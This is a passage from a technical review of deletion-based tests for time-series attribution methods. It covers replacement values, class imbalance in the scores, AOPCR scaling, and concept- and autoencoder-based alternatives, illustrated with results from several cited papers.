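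Other replacement rules have side effects too. If an accelerometer also registers gravity, zeros on all three axes mean free fall, which nobody in the dataset experienced. Using the mean of the series avoids this but can leave sudden jumps at the edges of the segment. A straight line between the segment's endpoints avoids the jumps, but like the mean it preserves the faulty watch's constant offset, so neither rule would change classifier A's label. Replacing more than half of the rotation trace with zeros would change it. The rule that produces the most realistic recording therefore does not always expose the cue.

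### One class can supply the whole score

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this problem in real data. They trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four large UCR datasets and applied five attribution methods to up to 300 test recordings per class. They then replaced 2% of the time steps at a time until they had replaced half the series. Their six main replacement rules included substituting zeros, a local average or random noise, and flipping the sign.

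To measure the imbalance between classes, they subtract a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the class averages. If the classes are equally large, the adjusted score is then simply the average of the worse class. These are the results for InceptionTime with zeros as the replacement and feature occlusion, a method that hides parts of the input and measures the change in output:

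| Dataset | Average degradation score | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FordA (2 classes) | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB (2 classes) | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer (2 classes) | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices (7 classes) | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA, one class contributed almost the entire score. Its average must have been about 0.41, while the deletions had almost no effect on the other class. The smaller loss on ElectricDevices may be misleading, because the penalty there averages the differences between all pairs of classes, which can obscure one very unusual class.

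An average like 0.205 therefore depends on the share of test recordings from each class. The same maps would score 0.33 if 80% of the recordings came from the responsive class and 0.08 if 20% did. The choice of replacement values can also change the sign of the score. On Wafer, the occlusion maps for InceptionTime scored 0.278 when the deleted segments were replaced with zeros and −0.204 when they were replaced with random noise.

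Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes, as in the standing example. They think this may also explain why, in an earlier comparison of 16 replacement rules, at most about 60% of the recordings in most datasets changed label under any rule.

A difference in scores between classes could be a correct result, but the penalty treats it as a defect. Some classifiers detect a pattern for one class and assign the other label whenever the pattern is absent. If a recording lacks the pattern, deleting parts of it should have no effect, however good the map is. Inserting the pattern would be a better test for that class. Separate scores for each class would be more informative than the average or the adjusted score.

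### When deletion and ground truth disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, which compares deletion scores with ground-truth masks. They generated eight two-class datasets of noisy 150-step series. Each series contains one signal at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets the signal is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long. Most of the networks were at least 90% accurate.

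They scored the maps by AUPRC, corrected for the share of the series that the signal covers. Averaged over two networks and three attribution methods, the maps matched the mask better for class 1 than for class 0 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. Across individual recordings, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

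The sine waves of different strength are a clear case. For ResNet with occlusion maps and zeros as the replacement, the scores were:

| | Class 0 (weak wave) | Class 1 (strong wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the mask | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| Degradation score | 0.561 | 0.231 |

Deleting parts of a weak wave leaves an even weaker one, so it seems odd that the prediction changes so much. One possible reason is that Baer and colleagues replaced single time steps, which leaves a jagged curve, and the network may have responded to the jagged parts as it would to a strong wave. Replacing whole segments would help test this.

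The reversal does not always occur. With InceptionTime, occlusion maps and zeros as the replacement values, class 1 had the higher degradation score in seven of the eight datasets. Comparing the classes is also complicated in the datasets where signal length differs, because the number of replaced steps matched the length of the signal. Class 1 recordings had 60 steps replaced and class 0 recordings only 30.

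Baer and colleagues conclude that a deletion score may not show whether a map has found the distinguishing signal. That is a good reason not to use the score in place of a mask, but it may still be an accurate measure of what the classifier uses. They acknowledge that a network may use only part of the signal, such as the step where a raised level begins, in which case a faithful map would match the mask poorly.

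### AOPCR and the scale of the class scores

Another common deletion score, AOPCR, is the area over the perturbation curve relative to random. *Sea-Net* calculates it from the score for the predicted class before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let s be this score for the original series, and sₘ the score after the mean of the series has replaced the top-ranked m% of time steps. The average drop is

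[0 + (s − s₁) + (s − s₂) + … + (s − s₁₀)] / 11

so the test stops at 10% of the series. The paper's printed formula ends here, but a figure caption describes AOPCR as the area between this curve and the one for a random order, so the drop under random deletion also has to come off.

Unlike probabilities, class scores have no fixed scale. If a score falls from 4 to 3 and then to 2, its average drop from the starting value is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. Multiplying all the class scores by 5 raises the average drop to 5 but doesn't change the predicted labels or the ranking of the time steps.

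*Sea-Net* found a difference of this size in practice. MILLET, the classifier with conjunctive pooling, had an AOPCR of 2.457 on the synthetic WebTraffic dataset when trained for at most 400 passes through the data. With its original recipe of 1,500 passes, its AOPCR was 12.060, 4.9 times as high. Its maps matched the planted signals slightly less well after the longer training, and NDCG fell from 0.681 to 0.643.

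The paper attributes the increase to the training budget alone, but its appendix shows that the shorter recipe also used early stopping and label smoothing. Label smoothing trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, which tends to keep its class scores small, so it may account for much of the gap. AOPCR values from networks trained differently are not comparable, which is why *Sea-Net* retrains its baselines.

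Scoring two models with the same procedure may not be enough to rank them. In the same experiments, a simple convolutional network with MILLET's pooling had a higher AOPCR (3.826) than the main SEA-Net model (2.498), but a much lower NDCG (0.533 against 0.765). The two metrics therefore rank the models in opposite orders, though the lower NDCG does not prove that the simpler network's maps were less faithful.

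Dividing each drop by the original score would cancel the factor of 5 in the example, but not a constant added to all the class scores. Such a constant changes the fraction without changing the probabilities. Probabilities avoid both problems, but they may barely change when the scores change a lot. In a two-class problem, if the predicted class's lead over the other class falls from 2 to 1, its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. If the lead falls from 10 to 5, the probability stays above 0.99.

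### Segments that replace or need each other

Suppose a recording consists of ten running strides, each ten time steps long, and a classifier outputs "running" if it detects at least three of them. The label doesn't change until eight strides have been deleted. AOPCR stops after deleting 10% of the series, and Baer and colleagues' test stops after 50%. Both scores would therefore be zero however the strides are ranked, even though the classifier depends only on strides.

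Deleting a single segment can therefore have no effect either because the classifier ignores it or because another segment can take its place. Deleting segments in groups distinguishes the two cases. In this example, the natural group is all the strides, and a figure could show the effect of deleting them together next to the effect of deleting each one alone. Shapley values include the effects of deleting groups but average them into one number per segment.

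Deletion can also misrepresent a classifier that responds to the order of events. Take a series with an upward peak followed by a downward one, and two classifiers that give these probabilities for its class:

| Series | Classifier that checks the order | Classifier that checks only presence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without the upward peak | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Without the downward peak | 0.50 | 0.50 |
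| Peaks exchanged | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Deleting one peak at a time gives identical results for both classifiers. A reader would correctly conclude that both peaks matter, but could not tell that their order determines the first classifier's label. Only swapping the peaks reveals this difference. For a class defined by the distance between two peaks, the equivalent test would be to move one of them.

### Should a replacement fit the rest of the recording?

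Zeros, means and sampled segments all ignore the surrounding series. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that this makes many attribution methods unsuitable for time series, where neighbouring values are related. "Marginal" here means that a method varies one value without regard to the others. The paper is about explanations that hold for a whole dataset, and it sets two conditions for them:

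- Two models that agree on every input that can occur must get the same explanation.
- An input must get a score of zero if it is statistically unrelated to the output once all the other inputs are known.

It tests the conditions on models with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and scores the importance of x₁. For the first two models, x₂ is a multiple of x₁ plus noise (x₂ = δx₁ + noise). For the third, x₂ equals δx₁ exactly:

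| Model output | Score required for x₁ | KernelSHAP | Plain gradient | ShapTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| βx₂ | Zero | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| βx₂ + γx₁ | Not zero | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) | Zero | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.80 |

ShapTime, a version of SHAP for time series, gives x₁ a large score even when the model ignores it, which is a mistake. But KernelSHAP and all four gradient methods in the paper handle the first two models correctly, so the general criticism that such methods confuse direct influence with influence through a neighbouring value does not hold for them in this example.

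The objection to these methods rests on the third model. Its last term is zero when x₂ = δx₁, which holds for all possible data, so on that data it gives the same output as the first model. By the paper's first condition, x₁ should get no credit. Yet changing x₁ alone changes the output. If β, γ, δ and both inputs are 1, the output is 1. If the sensor for x₁ then fails and reads 0, the output becomes 2, while the first model still gives 1. An engineer trying to learn what the model depends on would want x₁ to have a nonzero score.

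When x₁ and x₂ determine each other, knowing either one makes the other redundant. The second condition then implies that both should get zero, even though the model has no other inputs. The same problem arose with the interchangeable strides.

The paper also deals with forecasting models, which it expressly distinguishes from classification, and its evidence comes from linear formulas with two time steps. Its argument is a useful warning that marginal replacements can create impossible recordings, but it does not establish that such replacements give wrong results about a classifier.

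Some methods, such as FIT and WinIT, train a generator to fill the gap with values that are likely given the rest of the series. The paper considers these two close to meeting its conditions. If a researcher deleted one stride from a walking recording, a good generator would probably insert another stride, and the prediction would not change even if the classifier relied on strides. The test therefore measures how much information a segment adds to the rest of the recording, which can be much less than how much the classifier depends on that segment.

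### Trying several replacements

An easier precaution is to repeat the test with different replacement values. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* does this for a classifier that first describes each patch of a recording by its similarity to a small set of learned concepts. The similarities for each patch sum to 1, so replacing them with zeros creates a description that no real patch could have. The paper therefore repeats the test on Epilepsy, a dataset of brain recordings, with two valid replacements: equal similarity to all concepts, and the average similarities at the same position in the training data.

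The measure is the area under the accuracy curve as the deletions proceed, so a lower value means that accuracy fell sooner. With equal similarities as the replacement, the area was 0.751 for the paper's own ranking, 0.763 for a gradient-based version of SHAP and 0.788 for a random order. Both rankings also beat the random order when the replacement was the average similarities. The result is therefore less likely to be due to one peculiar replacement, but the advantage over chance is small.

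The winning ranking orders the patches by how closely they resemble their nearest concept, and the program finds the concepts without using the labels or the classifier. A ranking can evidently do well in a deletion test without containing any information about the classifier, perhaps because patches that closely resemble a concept are useful to almost any classifier. A good score is evidence that the top patches matter to the classifier being tested, but not that the ranking method detected how the classifier uses them.

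### Removing a concept instead of a segment

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, avoid flat lines and gaps by changing a recording through a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder converts the recording into a long list of concept activations, most of them zero, and its decoder converts the list back into a series. Training reduces

squared reconstruction error + η · (number of active concepts)

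where η sets how strongly the program favours short descriptions. To test a concept, one changes its activation, decodes the list and gives the new series to the classifier. The concept's causal effect is the resulting change in the classifier's output, averaged over the dataset. Since the decoder has learned to reproduce real recordings, the altered series should resemble them more than one with a flat stretch would. Training also uses the classifier's outputs for altered series, so the concepts reflect the classifier as well as the data.

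Oublal and colleagues prove that their method ranks the effects of two changes correctly if its errors are small enough compared with the gap between the effects. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.25 and each estimate may be off by 0.02, the estimates will be in the right order. If each may be off by 0.03, the estimates could be 0.27 and 0.28, which reverses the order. The error is measured against what the classifier would output after an exact change to the concept, and nobody can observe that output with real recordings.

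The proof also assumes that the classifier gives nearly the same output for a recording and its reconstruction, which is easy to check. If the autoencoder smoothed away the faulty watch's offset, classifier A would stop labelling the reconstructed recordings "badminton". Changing one activation can also alter the decoded series in several places and variables, which is a harder problem for explaining a highlighted segment. The measured effect is then the effect of the whole concept and can't be attributed to the part of the recording where the concept is most visible.

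### Training again on what remains

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to delete the highlighted parts from all the recordings and train a new classifier on the rest. Because the new classifier is trained on the altered recordings, a drop in accuracy is not due to their being unfamiliar. But the test no longer concerns the original classifier. If that classifier relied on one of two nearly identical accelerometers, the new one would use the other, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the deleted sensor had not mattered to the original.

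According to Baer and colleagues, Turbé and colleagues instead include altered recordings in the original training, so that such recordings are not new to the network when it is tested. The network they test is therefore the same one they trained. This works well if that network is also the one in use, but the results may not apply to a network trained only on intact recordings.

Training a new classifier on the highlighted parts alone, as Schwenke and Atzmueller did, has the opposite weakness. The new classifier could identify badminton perfectly from the racket swing, even though classifier A ignores it.
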